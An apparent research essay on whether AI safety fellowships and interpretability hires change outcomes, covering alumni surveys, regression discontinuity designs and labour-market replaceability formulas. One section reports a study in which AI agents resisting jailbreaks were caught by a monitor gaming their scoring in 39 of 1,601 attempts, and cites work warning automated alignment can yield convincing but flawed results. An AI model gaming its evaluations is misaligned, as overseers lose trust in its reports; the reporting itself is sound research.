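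MATS's 2024 survey of alumni from its first four programmes is probably the most informative one published. Of the 72 people who replied (46% of those eligible), 78% were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. The share among everyone eligible could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them did.

MATS also asked about the counterfactual, but only for particular outcomes such as publications. Of the respondents, 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The report doesn't show how many chose the weaker answer, "possibly". A further 10% thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. These answers don't show what career the person would otherwise have had, because someone who would have written a different alignment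 paper at another organisation could still truthfully say that this one wouldn't exist.

The same survey gives some evidence that many alumni would have entered the field anyway. Asked about the stipend, 30% said they would have taken part for nothing, and people that motivated tend to get in somehow. This evidence is weak, though, because when MATS followed up with some earlier alumni who had named low stipend figures, they mentioned savings, other funding, jobs to go back to, and the free housing and food. They also knew by then how useful the programme had been. Nor does willingness to work unpaid show that they would have known how to find a mentor without the programme.

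There is less evidence for other programmes. In 2026 BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, said publicly that a quarter of its graduates find impactful roles within six months, but it did not define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted. AI Safety Camp is the only one of the 17 to have commissioned an outside assessment and published all of it. The assessors warned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so those who seem to have taken a big step into the field might have done so without it.

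A programme's graduates may do well because of how it selected them, even if it had little effect on their careers. Suppose a programme admits 60 of 400 applicants. Because it chooses well, 45 of the 60 would have become safety researchers without it, and with its help 48 do. The programme can accurately report that 80% of its graduates work in safety, but it has changed the careers of only three people. Simply comparing its graduates with everyone it turned down would also confuse selection with effect. At MATS, 40% of accepted scholars had a perfect score on a programming test, compared with 15% of the applicants who took it, so we'd expect the accepted group to have better careers even without the programme.

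Asking the 48 what they would otherwise have done doesn't solve the problem. Most of them got their job through the programme, perhaps because a mentor introduced them to the employer, so they remember in detail how it helped, but they never saw the route they would otherwise have taken. They may also feel grateful, and the most grateful people are the most likely to fill in the form. Memory can also lead people to understate the programme's effect. Someone whose priorities it changed may come to believe that she was always going to work on safety.

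When MATS published the results of a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, it warned that successful and engaged people were more likely to reply and that the answers about its own influence were subjective. It advised treating the survey as evidence about the upper bound of its impact. The problem also arises outside AI safety. MSRI (2019), a mathematics institute in Berkeley, called the counterfactual the most difficult issue in evaluating the effects of its postdoctoral fellowships.

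Surveys are better at finding individual cases where the programme mattered a lot. One of the alumni told MATS that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without it. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, an organisation that studies how structure forms inside networks during training, thinks that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. I would be inclined to trust

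 a founder's account of one such decision more than a pooled percentage, though founders also have reasons to be generous to the people who helped them.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

With little extra work, the programmes could better estimate what their participants would otherwise have done, because they turn down most applicants and keep everyone's scores and contact details. Applicants who narrowly missed a place are probably very similar to those who narrowly got one, so the programmes could compare what the two groups went on to do, using a method called regression discontinuity design.

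First the researchers decide what counts as success, for example working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision. They should publish this definition before looking at any data, so that nobody can choose a measure because it makes the programme look good. Then they take the old application scores, find the cut-off, and look up what people on both sides of it went on to do. Much of this is visible on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so the study doesn't depend on survey responses. Ideally the person who classifies the careers doesn't know who got in.

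Better applicants will tend to have better careers on both sides of the cut-off, so the researchers fit a trend to each side and see whether there is a jump where the two meet:

effect at the cut-off = expected outcome just above it − expected outcome just below it

If 55% of applicants just above a programme's admission cutoff work in safety and 40% of those just below it do, the programme has raised the chance of working in safety by 15 percentage points for applicants near the cutoff. Social scientists have used similar designs to study early-career research grants and start-up accelerators.

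The method requires that applicants near the admission cutoff be similar except in whether they got in. That seems plausible here. One senior researcher reviewed his ratings of 60 junior safety researchers and found that he had initially rated the two who did best "somewhat above average" and "below average". MATS has described the applicants it narrowly rejects as generally quite talented.

MATS already has part of the data. For *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, it linked its fellows' application records to their later papers, using a tracker with 584 entries. A study of the cut-off would need the same information about people who weren't fellows, and their consent or some other legal basis for using their applications this way.

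Finding the cut-off is not simple. In the winter of 2023–24, mentors at MATS chose their own scholars and accepted anywhere from 2.6% to 33% of their applicants, so each mentor had a separate cut-off. The 2026 process was more centralised. About 2,200 people applied to MATS, about the top 600 by score went on to a final stage, and about 120 got offers. The cut-off at 600 is clear, but passing it only let people apply to particular mentors. If 5% of those just above it eventually got a place, a true effect of 20 percentage points from attending would appear as a jump of just one point, which no study of this size could detect. The mentors' ranked lists are more promising and would allow a separate estimate for interpretability, but each list is short.

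Small numbers are a problem even with a perfect cut-off. LASR Labs, a London research programme, takes 12 to 16 people at a time, and ARENA takes about 30. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share working on safety, even a simple comparison needs about 170 people in each group, and a discontinuity design needs more. With 30 in each group, the rise would have to be over 30 points to have the same chance of being detected. A single programme that ran the study and found no effect would learn very little, and a hostile reader might wrongly conclude that the programme doesn't work. Pooling several programmes would increase the sample but wouldn't show which of them made the difference.

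Programme staff have a more basic objection, that they don't run the programme for the people near the admissions cutoff. An organiser who admits 15 people may expect the best three to achieve more than the other twelve together. The study doesn't compare those three with anyone, because nobody equally good was turned down. One answer is that the programme may make more difference to marginal applicants, since outstanding ones are the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible for getting a job, but bringing forward one exceptional researcher's work by a year might be worth more than several marginal careers. The study can therefore help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist.

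Getting researchers into safety work sooner is a benefit in itself, and MATS has argued that the immediate hiring of its alumni understates the good it does by accelerating researchers. A study can account for this by recording how long each person took to get a first safety job. If the admitted applicants took six months and the others took fourteen, the programme gained eight months per person, even if everyone eventually got a safety job.

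A lottery among the strongest applicants would give cleaner evidence and would cover some of the people the organisers care about most. But mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with, and weaker cohorts would be a serious loss if powerful AI is only a few years away. It also seems unfair to turn away the best candidate by chance, though less so if the ranking among good candidates is mostly noise and everyone knows the rules beforehand. Looking up what happened to people who applied three years ago avoids all of these objections.

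Pooling won't fix two further problems. Applicants whom MATS rejects may join Astra or ARENA instead, so the study would compare MATS with its rivals and provide little evidence about what would happen if none of them existed. Admitted and rejected applicants also compete for jobs. If an admitted applicant gets a post that would otherwise have gone to someone who narrowly missed out, the study will show a difference of one safety researcher between the groups, even though the total number in the field is unchanged.

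### Recording which field people entered

Even a large, careful study could leave the physicist's friends no closer to an answer if it recorded only whether people went into AI safety. Here are two invented programmes, with the careers of 100 people just below the cutoff and 100 just above it.

| Field after eighteen months | Programme A, below | Programme A, above | Programme B, below | Programme B, above |
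|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 15 | 35 | 15 | 45 |
| Other safety research | 25 | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| Capabilities research | 35 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Outside AI | 25 | 25 | 40 | 15 |

Both programmes raise the number of people in safety from 40 to 55, so they would look equal in a study that counted only people in safety. But Programme A gets most of its new interpretability researchers from capabilities teams, whereas Programme B gets them from other safety work and from outside AI, and also sends ten extra people into capabilities research.

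Suppose that one interpretability career offsets the harm of one capabilities career, and that a career in other safety research offsets two. Leaving replaceability aside, Programme A gains 20 from interpretability, loses 10 from other safety research and gains 15 by reducing capabilities research, for a net gain of 25. Programme B gains 30, loses 30 and loses another 10, for a net loss of 10.

The change in the capabilities row is especially useful because it estimates p_C − e, the difference in the formula's middle term, and researchers can measure it without asking people what they would otherwise have done. But eighteen months is too short to see most later exits, so researchers would have to look up the same people again after five or ten years.

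They would also have to classify jobs more carefully than the existing surveys do. In the 2025 survey by MATS, 94% of the 18 respondents from one cohort count as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% as working at a frontier lab, so the categories overlap. Neither an employer's name nor a LinkedIn title such as "member of technical staff" shows whether someone studies a model's internals or works on making the next one larger. Classifying people at the big AI companies would require reading their papers or asking them what they work on.

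## Whether someone else would have filled the interpretability post

If the physicist had turned the job down, the interpretability team would probably have hired somebody else. The search might have taken months, though, and the person it found might have done less. It is also possible that the team only created the post because she was available. The replacement share of the interpretability post, a, combines these possibilities:

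a = m(1 − d)r

Here m is the chance that the post would exist without her, d is the fraction of her tenure during which the post would otherwise have been empty, and r is the next applicant's output as a fraction of hers. Suppose she would stay for four years, the post would certainly exist without her, the team would need six more months to find someone else, and that person would do 80% as much. Then d is 1/8 and a is 0.7, so 30% of her work is extra.

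It is easy to overestimate r by ignoring supervision. Suppose the physicist does ten units of work a year but keeps her supervisor from doing two, while the runner-up would do eight and keep the supervisor from doing five. Based on their output alone, r is 8/10, or 0.8. Subtracting the supervisor's lost work leaves eight units for the physicist and three for the runner-up, so r is 3/8, or 0.375.

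### Fixed posts, mentors' places and new organisations

At a large AI company, the physicist's post is probably one of a fixed number that management has approved. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety in the last quarter of 2025, and found that headcount limits had kept some larger organisations from growing even though they clearly had the capacity. A team under such a limit is unlikely to leave an approved post empty for long if it has a decent applicant. So m is close to 1, d is small, and a depends almost entirely on how good the next applicant is.

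A place with a mentor on a training programme is even easier to fill. MATS had about 18 applicants for every offer it made in 2026, and it kept a waiting list. If the physicist had declined, somebody on the list could have taken her place almost at once. An extra interpretability mentor also doesn't necessarily add places for the field. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to shift its portfolio away from interpretability, and a programme with that aim might accept a new interpretability mentor and turn down another.

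Many research fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, perhaps because the remaining applicants fall below their standard. Someone who meets the standard at one of these fellowships displaces nobody, even if hundreds of people applied.

The replacement share should be lowest when the recruit creates the post, for example by founding an organisation, because m could then be close to zero. But research that nobody else was about to start may still get done later. Jesse Hoogland guessed that something like Timaeus's research agenda would have appeared anyway, more than a year later. If the delay were exactly one year and the later version were equally good, four of the agenda's first five years of work would have happened without its founders, and a would be 0.8 over that period.

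Founders also create jobs for other people, which is a benefit. But a new organisation needs grants and senior staff, and may take both from existing teams. A founder who creates two posts and fills them with experienced interpretability researchers from another group leaves that group with two vacancies that are hard to fill.

### Many applicants and few supervisors

AI safety research fellowships were on course to produce between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than three times the roughly 600 people whom *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted as working full-time on technical AI safety. This comparison exaggerates the competition for jobs, because some fellows work on policy and some are counted more than once after attending several programmes in a row. Even so, existing teams seem unlikely to be able to employ most of the graduates.

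The interviews by MATS suggest that technical teams are limited mainly by a lack of senior people. Each senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality of the work suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Teams therefore look for people who need very little supervision and can contribute straight away, which usually means experienced researchers. Other reviews of hiring in the field report the same shortage and describe research managers as particularly hard to find. A good research manager needn't be an outstanding researcher, so some people who plan to do interpretability themselves might contribute more by managing others who do it.

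MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, with no counts of vacancies or applicants. It also chose whom to interview. MATS is funded to train junior researchers, which arguably makes its finding more credible, since a training programme has little to gain from telling funders that the field struggles to absorb juniors. The report's predictions deserve less weight. In 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues reported on 31 similar interviews for MATS, and when a reader asked how well that report had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't specifically checked.

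None of this evidence is specifically about interpretability. There seem to be no published figures for how many interpretability posts are open, how many people apply for each, or how long they stay empty. Interpretability places at MATS were among its most competitive, and newcomers have favoured the topic, so junior applicants probably face at least as much competition as in other areas. Whether interpretability also has a worse shortage of supervisors than other safety research is unknown.

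None of the 17 training programmes in the audit discussed earlier had published anything on whether employers could have hired someone equally good. The closest thing is a remark by 80,000 Hours that 15 of its headhunting placements went to candidates whom the employer wasn't otherwise considering. This doesn't show that the employers would have done worse without these candidates.

Employers could supply much better evidence with little effort. Whenever a team makes a hire, it could write down who else was in the final group and what it would have done if the successful candidate had never applied. We would learn more about whether someone else would have filled the post from a few dozen such answers from interpretability teams than from all the surveys of participants. However, managers who have just made an offer may be inclined to think their choice was by far the best.

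### The case for calling a junior hire a substitution

Suppose interpretability teams can supervise 100 new people this year, and 300 applicants are worth supervising. If a programme trains another 50, the teams still hire 100 people, and the programme adds only whatever its graduates do better than the people they displace. More money for salaries wouldn't help, because the teams are short of supervisors. On this view, a is close to 1 for nearly every junior hire.

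The argument depends on the applicant being similar to the other applicants. If teams turn away hundreds of juniors while searching for someone who can work alone, the next applicant may be no use to them, and a candidate who can work alone may have a replacement share near zero. Our physicist is somewhere in between. She has spent years on her own research, which most applicants to a fellowship haven't, but she is new to neural networks and would need guidance at first. Two people who answer the same advertisement can therefore have very different values of a, and the number of applicants doesn't determine either value.

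One reply to the substitution argument is that training programmes save employers work even if they don't add researchers to the field. According to the MATS interviews, employers most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a reference from someone they trust who has worked with them. A fellowship gives a mentor months to form an opinion of a candidate, so an employer can skip some of its own search. If this saves a senior researcher 40 hours, the field gains a week of senior researchers' time, which is its scarcest resource.

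But this benefit comes from the programme and doesn't make any particular recruit harder to replace. Programmes also may not screen people well. Some employers told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials so they could look at four or five times as many people.

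The graduates' reports are also ambiguous. When MATS asked alumni how it had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to the field's output wherever the person ends up. A stronger résumé may just help someone get a job ahead of an equally good candidate, though it can also help an employer notice a researcher it would have overlooked.

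Another reply is that programmes and early offers get people into research sooner. This is a gain if the post would otherwise have stood empty, or if the recruit creates it. But if the number of posts is fixed, the physicist's extra year in interpretability keeps somebody else out of the job for that year. Today's juniors will also become supervisors, but if teams can take on only 100 juniors a year, they will have about the same number of experienced people in five years whichever 100 they choose. To relieve the shortage of supervisors, a programme would have to find people who become good supervisors unusually quickly, or free existing supervisors from other work.

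The most important reply is that the best candidate may be much better than the next. Todd suggested that the top candidate might have twice the impact of the marginal one. If that is true of interpretability, *a* could be 0.5 in a field with thousands of applicants. But this requires that researchers differ a lot in what they achieve and that employers can tell in advance who will achieve more.

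### How well employers can tell candidates apart

Lawrence Chan collected data on how well a senior researcher had judged the promise of 60 junior safety researchers. The senior researcher rated them on a ten-point scale and later reviewed his ratings. The average change was only 0.05 points, so he had been neither too generous nor too harsh overall. But the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, and neither of the two people who eventually did best had stood out at first.

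People often cite these numbers to show that early impressions are close to worthless, which may be too strong. A typical change of 1.37 points is large if most of the ratings were between 5 and 7, and modest if they ranged from 2 to 9. If the early and late ratings were equally spread out, with standard deviation σ, the correlation between them is

ρ = 1 − 1.37² / (2σ²)

which is 0.06 when σ is 1 and 0.77 when σ is 2. The early ratings could have been nearly useless or quite good. The same person also gave both ratings, so his first opinion may have influenced his second and made him look more consistent than he was. The fate of the top two is more telling for hiring, because employers care most about the top of the list, but it is only two people.

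MATS has tested its own selection with more data, checking in *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* how well applications predicted the ratings that mentors gave fellows during the programme. In three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each, the applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. These figures probably overstate the applications' predictive power, since a statistical model with several predictors and so few people will fit some of the noise. MATS concluded that ranking people within the top fifth of applicants is largely guesswork.

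Applications would presumably do better at separating strong candidates from hopeless ones, whom MATS didn't admit and so couldn't rate. That doesn't help much here, because the physicist's replacement would be another strong candidate.

A rough calculation shows what this means for a. Suppose 20 good candidates compete for one post, and their scores and real ability both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two, about what MATS found in its two better cohorts. On average, the top scorer is 0.46 standard deviations ahead of the next in score but only half as far ahead in expected ability, and she is the better researcher about 57% of the time. Even if ability matters so much that someone one standard deviation above average gets 2.7 times as much done, the team should expect only about 25% more from its first choice than from its second, which makes r about 0.8. If the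 team could measure ability perfectly, r would be closer to 0.6.

So large differences between researchers don't by themselves make a hire hard to replace. When the team offered the physicist the job, the runner-up was nearly as likely to turn out to be brilliant. That remains true even if the physicist proves brilliant and the team rightly thinks it could never have replaced her.

*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* gives some mundane reasons for this. Reviewers in the first round of UC Berkeley's AI PhD admissions are expected to spend about ten minutes on each application. Some people interview badly at eight in the morning, and others have just solved a problem like the one in the coding test. In one case, a clerical error led an employer to reject a candidate whom it later hired for the same job. The post also mentions a few people who gave up on AI safety after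 being turned down by MATS or REMIX, an interpretability programme run by the non-profit Redwood Research. For them, losing a place to someone no better meant leaving the field, a harm that *a* doesn't include.

Employers who have worked with a candidate know more about them than an application shows, so r may be lower for people hired through a fellowship. References influence decisions. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that a reference from an AI safety organisation was the strongest signal of whether a mentor would rank an applicant at all. This is evidence of what mentors trust, but their trust could be misplaced.

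Research taste, the ability to pick promising questions, is perhaps the most essential skill according to the MATS interviews, and it may be the hardest to judge. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, asked ten safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. At first, their preferences between two proposals matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they had discussed the proposals in pairs and when they felt strongly confident. Judging a person over several months is easier than judging a page of text, but an interviewer who asks a candidate for research ideas has a task much like theirs.

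### Automated researchers as the next applicant

By 2026, a team that can't hire the physicist can instead give more of the work to AI systems. The people MATS interviewed expected demand for junior technical staff who mainly carry out other people's ideas to fall within two to five years. They also said senior engineers get much more out of these tools, because juniors tend to accept bad code that somebody later has to rewrite. So the posts most at risk are the junior ones, which most newcomers apply for.

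*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence on what automated researchers can do in safety. It covers ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception, flattering the user, and giving in to prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. For each, a team of five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behaviour out of a small open model. An agent read the literature, proposed a method, wrote it up, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. It repeated this for up to 48 hours, with access to the other agents' results. The rules barred the agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour or training on the test data, and disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics,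 general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents' top-scoring methods beat the untrained model on all ten problems, including a test the agents had never seen. The best methods also beat the untrained model on almost every problem in simulated conversations of one, three and five turns, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours per idea. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems that the researchers tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours. At $4 an hour per agent, a team of five would cost about $130 in model fees for that time, excluding the cost of the processors. One researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. Starting the agents from a human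 idea made no noticeable difference to their results.

The comparison favoured the agents. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, whereas the agents could learn from one attempt before making the next, and their result is the best of about 150 scored attempts. A real employee would also get to try again. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. The agents also needed monitoring. A monitor caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

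None of the ten tasks was interpretability research. The closest link is that some of the agents' methods for resisting malicious prompts edited the "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that controls whether it declines a request. Human researchers discovered that pattern and published it in 2024. The agents were good at using an interpretability result, which might make such results more valuable, but the study didn't test whether they could have found one.

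Whether interpretability work can be scored matters a lot. If the physicist's job is to find an edit that stops a model from lying, agents can try hundreds of edits and keep the one that works best. But if her job is to explain why the model lies, a wrong explanation can look as convincing as a right one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much safety research is hard to check, so agents automating it could produce compelling results that contain systematic errors, and people would become confident in a system that isn't safe.

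The agents also seem to be poor at choosing what to work on. Baig and colleagues used their researchers' scores to select 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly and confidently preferred one proposal to the other. Other researchers agreed with the preference 77% of the time. The best AI model agreed 60% of the time, and the rest did no better than chance. Good judgement mattered less in the experiment by Chen and colleagues because the agents could try nearly everything. An interpretability team can't do that if each experiment takes a month.

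For now, agents look like a plausible replacement for a junior researcher whose tasks have clear scores, and a poor one for somebody who decides which questions to ask or notices that an explanation is wrong. But the replacement share, a, covers the physicist's whole career in interpretability, not just its first year. Suppose she stays for ten years, and a is 0.5 for the first two and 0.95 afterwards because agents have learned to do most of what she does. Her average replacement share is then 0.86, and about 71% of what she adds comes in the first two years.

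## Whether someone else would have filled the capabilities role

Suppose the physicist also had an offer from a team that trains larger models and turned it down. How much capabilities research the world lost as a result depends on c, the replacement share of the capabilities role. The harm she would do by moving to such a team later also depends on c.

A rough formula for this share is

c = 1 − α(1 − fr)

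Here f is the number of people, between 0 and 1, who enter capabilities research because she stays out, and r is what such a person achieves as a fraction of what she would have achieved. Others therefore replace a fraction fr of her labour. α measures how much progress depends on researchers rather than computers, so 1% more labour speeds up progress by α%. If computers are the only limit, α is 0 and her absence changes nothing, because her colleagues use her share of the machines. With f at 0.75, r at 0.8 and α at 0.5, c is 0.8.

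Those values are invented. Nobody seems to have measured f or r for AI companies, and most of the public argument about replaceability leaves α out.

### How one departure changes total employment

The textbook model that gave the effect of a newcomer on a labour market also gives the effect of someone leaving it. Suppose AI companies employ 1,000 capabilities researchers at $500,000 a year. For each $1,000 rise in pay, the companies want one fewer researcher, and three more qualified people become willing to do the work.

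Now one researcher leaves for interpretability and doesn't intend to come back. The companies still want 1,000 people but only 999 are available, so they bid up pay. Once pay has risen by $250, they want 999.75 researchers and that many are available. One person left, but employment fell by only a quarter of a job, so f is 0.75. As before, this is best read as a 75% chance that someone new comes in.

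In general

f = S / (D + S)

where S and D again measure how strongly supply and demand respond to pay. In the example, a 1% rise in pay attracts 1.5% more researchers and reduces the number the companies want by 0.5%. If we swap the two responses, so that $1,000 brings in one more person and costs three posts, employment falls by three quarters of a job and f is only 0.25.

People often say that the big AI companies are rich enough to fill any vacancy, but a company's wealth doesn't tell us much about f, because it is compatible with two nearly opposite hiring policies. A rich company may have decided that a team needs exactly 50 people and be willing to pay whatever that takes. D is then close to zero, and f is close to 1 as long as somebody responds to higher pay. Or the company may want every good researcher it can get at the going rate. D is then very large and f is close to 0, because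 the person who left wasn't keeping anybody out. If there is nobody left to attract, f is zero however much the company offers.

It is also easy to look at the wrong supply. One company can often fill a post quickly by hiring from a rival, but the rival then has a vacancy of its own. If we care about the total amount of capabilities research, what matters is how many people come in from outside it, for example from universities, ordinary software jobs or safety teams. That number is bound to respond less to pay than the number of applicants to a single company does. (Anyone who uses a field-wide f has already followed the vacancies from one capabilities team to the next, and shouldn't subtract the rival's loss a second time.)

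The value of f also depends on how much time people have to retrain. Few people could learn to train large models well within a month of hearing that the pay had gone up, but many could within three years. We should therefore expect f to be higher for a whole career than for one urgent project.

### The argument over working at frontier companies

Most writing about c comes from a debate over whether people who worry about AI risk should work at frontier companies, which train the most capable models. In its review of such jobs, 80,000 Hours considers the argument that taking a slightly harmful one makes no real difference because so many people apply. It in effect calls this argument "not that strong" and gives several reasons besides Todd's moral point about harmful work.

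An offer is evidence that you would do the work better than the next person on the list, which is a reason to decline if the work is harmful. But the effect may not be large. If selection is as noisy as it appears to be in the MATS data, a team should expect only about 25% more from its first choice than from its second. AI companies may choose better, since they can run more interviews and harder tests, but the argument shows only that r is below 1.

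80,000 Hours also thinks that high salaries and fast hiring suggest a serious shortage of talent. I don't think these two facts support the same conclusion. High salaries suggest that an extra researcher is worth a lot to the company. But a company that grows quickly has evidently found people to hire, which is what we'd expect if supply responds well to pay. To tell whether talent is scarce, we would want to know how much a company had to raise its ordinary salaries to double its staff.

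80,000 Hours says that more talent means more work gets done, and that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. The first claim is right whenever D is above zero. The second may be reasonable advice for someone choosing a job, but ignoring replaceability amounts to setting c at zero, which is a strong assumption when estimating a hire's effect.

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (Ellen, 2024) argues that even safety researchers do harm by working at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. In the exchange that followed, someone asked why it would be worse for a safety-minded person to fill a role there than for anybody else, and whether such people were more capable. Ellen answered that he would rather see less talented people join. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that if you don't take the job, someone with less skill and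 less concern for safety will. This commenter would even defend taking a capabilities job, on the grounds that somebody else would do the work about as well but without your beliefs.

Ellen and the commenter partly agree about replacement, since both expect the substitute to be somewhat worse. Ellen welcomes this because he thinks the company does harm, while the commenter, who thinks concerned employees make the company more careful, regrets it. But the case for taking the capabilities job depends on the substitute being nearly as good at the work. If the substitute were much worse, taking the job would speed up the company, and the employee's influence would have to make up for that.

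An engineer of ordinary skill could have unusual concern for safety and some way of acting on it, so this combination isn't contradictory. But the plan is uncomfortable because it depends on her not being too good at her job. Opponents of these jobs add that anyone a frontier company would hire as a researcher could probably do good research elsewhere.

Some defenders of the jobs object that the opponents are inconsistent, because they expect one more engineer to hasten dangerous AI but don't expect one more safety researcher to make it any safer. The complaint seems fair, since either effect would be tiny as a share of the whole and a person could reasonably care about both. The opponents can still say that the companies put far more effort into capabilities and will use safety results to sell products, but that argument is about the relative size of two small effects and has little to do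 with replaceability.

The same confusion affects a popular argument from numbers. One of the experts 80,000 Hours consulted compared a single newcomer with the 6,000 authors at a machine-learning conference and concluded that the newcomer would barely advance capabilities. But one researcher in 6,000 can still be irreplaceable. If she does the average amount of harm and nobody takes her place, c is 0, and the world has one full career less of capabilities research. The expert also pointed out that companies already have billions of dollars' worth of incentives to do this work. That is more relevant, because demand that strong may lead them to replace anyone who leaves.

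Ellen's better point is that considering one person's decision alone is limiting. If the physicist declines, the companies replace her with someone who was almost willing to join already. If 200 of the 1,000 researchers in the example declined, the companies would have to hire people who want much more money or have much less ability. Both f and r would be lower for the 200th refusal than for the first.

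A public refusal might also change how many people want the jobs at a given salary. Ellen wanted 80,000 Hours to stop listing jobs at these companies, so that a whole community would notice. Another commenter suggested that the listings lend the companies 80,000 Hours' reputation for wanting people to do good. A member of 80,000 Hours' staff replied that working at the companies, even outside safety, can be the best step for some readers. Nobody in the exchange had data on how many people the listings attract. But a programme that sends graduates to frontier companies could also improve the companies' reputation, and make their other vacancies easier to fill.

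### What very large pay offers reveal

In 2025 Meta and some of its rivals began offering a few AI researchers far more than even well-paid engineers earn. This is some evidence, though not proof, that capabilities researchers are nearly irreplaceable. An expert consulted by 80,000 Hours had already described AI as having an "extreme concentration of talent", with the best researchers and engineers single-handedly responsible for a lot of progress. The expert reasoned that each talented person who chooses safety over capabilities has double the impact, because the choice slows capabilities work as well as adding to safety work.

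The best few researchers may be hard to replace, but their enormous pay doesn't show that they are. Suppose a company is about to spend $50 billion on computers. One researcher's ideas would make the machines 1% more productive, and the next candidate's ideas would make them 0.8% more productive. The difference is worth 0.2% of $50 billion, so the company could sensibly pay $100 million extra to get the first researcher. Yet the replacement share, r, is 0.8, because the next candidate would have achieved 80% of the same gain.

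Some of her value to the company may not come from extra research. She may know what her last employer is working on. Her name may impress investors who can't judge technical talent. And because much of the profit in AI comes from the months when a company has a better model than its competitors, reaching a capability slightly sooner can earn the company a lot of money while making little difference to when the industry reaches it. A company could rationally pay for any of these even if the field would have advanced almost as fast without her.

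The offers are even less informative about people like the physicist. If 20 researchers earn $100 million and another 1,980 earn $1 million, average pay is nearly $2 million, but the median is still $1 million. A bidding war over the 20 could double the average again even if the companies had no trouble hiring the rest. If ordinary applicants were scarce, offers to them would rise or posts would stay open for months.

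A programme can't just use the median, though, because its effect depends on the total. Suppose that 100 of its recruits would otherwise have done capabilities research. For 99 of them, c is 0.8 and they would have done one unit of work each, so each would have added 0.2 units. The other would have done 30 units, and c for her is only 0.2, so she would have added 24. Keeping her out accounts for more than half of the capabilities research that the programme prevents. If it trains her and she then leaves for a capabilities team, she could undo the good done by keeping everyone else.

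If a brilliant researcher doesn't work on capabilities, someone else may still have the same ideas. An expert consulted by 80,000 Hours noted that some capabilities work has less counterfactual impact because other people are already doing something very similar. If three companies are looking for the same improvement to training, and the physicist's team would have found it in March, her absence may delay it by the weeks until another team finds it. The length of the delay depends on how different her ideas are and whether the first company to find the improvement publishes it. Another expert considered the opposite extreme, someone with an insight that would bring AGI forward by six months, and advised that person not to tell their employer.

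The harm someone does also depends on the type of work. 80,000 Hours has the impression that building larger models, with more data and computing power, contributes most to the arrival of very powerful AI, while adapting finished models and building applications contributes less directly. Someone hard to replace on a product team might therefore do less harm than an easily replaced member of a team that works on scaling. A high salary in either job doesn't indicate how harmful the work is.

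### What happened in other fields

Economists have measured what happens when the demand for scientists, or the number of them, suddenly changes, though none of their studies concerns AI companies.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that most research spending goes to pay, and that higher pay does little to increase the number of scientists. He used wage data from a large US household survey and found that federal research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, particularly in jobs related to defence, such as physicist. He argued that the usual estimates of how much research this spending produces may therefore be 30 to 50% too high.

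The pattern across occupations supports this reading. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a column on the writer Virginia Postrel's website, Goolsbee found large effects on pay in the kinds of engineering that defence projects relied on, such as aeronautical and electrical engineering. Engineers in fields that did little defence work, such as civil and chemical engineering, got no such rise. If people could easily move between these jobs, we'd expect the higher pay to spread.

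This suggests a low S for the physicist. If AI companies respond to her absence by offering more money, much of it goes to people who already work for them. But estimates that are 30 to 50% too high imply that at least two thirds of the expected research still happens, so supply isn't completely fixed. Goolsbee also concluded that the government takes researchers away from private firms by raising wages. An AI company that replaces the physicist probably takes someone from another employer in a similar way. Whether that is good or bad depends on what the replacement was doing there.

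Supply may be more responsive in AI, because a good programmer or physicist can become useful to an AI company much sooner than the decade it can take to train an aeronautical engineer from scratch. The companies also hire from all over the world. But very few people have trained a model at the largest scale, and nobody can learn to do it without access to the machines. Goolsbee's result may fit those people quite well but not the typical recruit.

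Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied a sudden change in the number of researchers. For decades, Soviet mathematicians had little contact with the West, and the two groups specialised in different things. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. When the Soviet Union collapsed, over 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those 336 were exceptionally good, and published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with about 7 for the Americans who had been active before they came.

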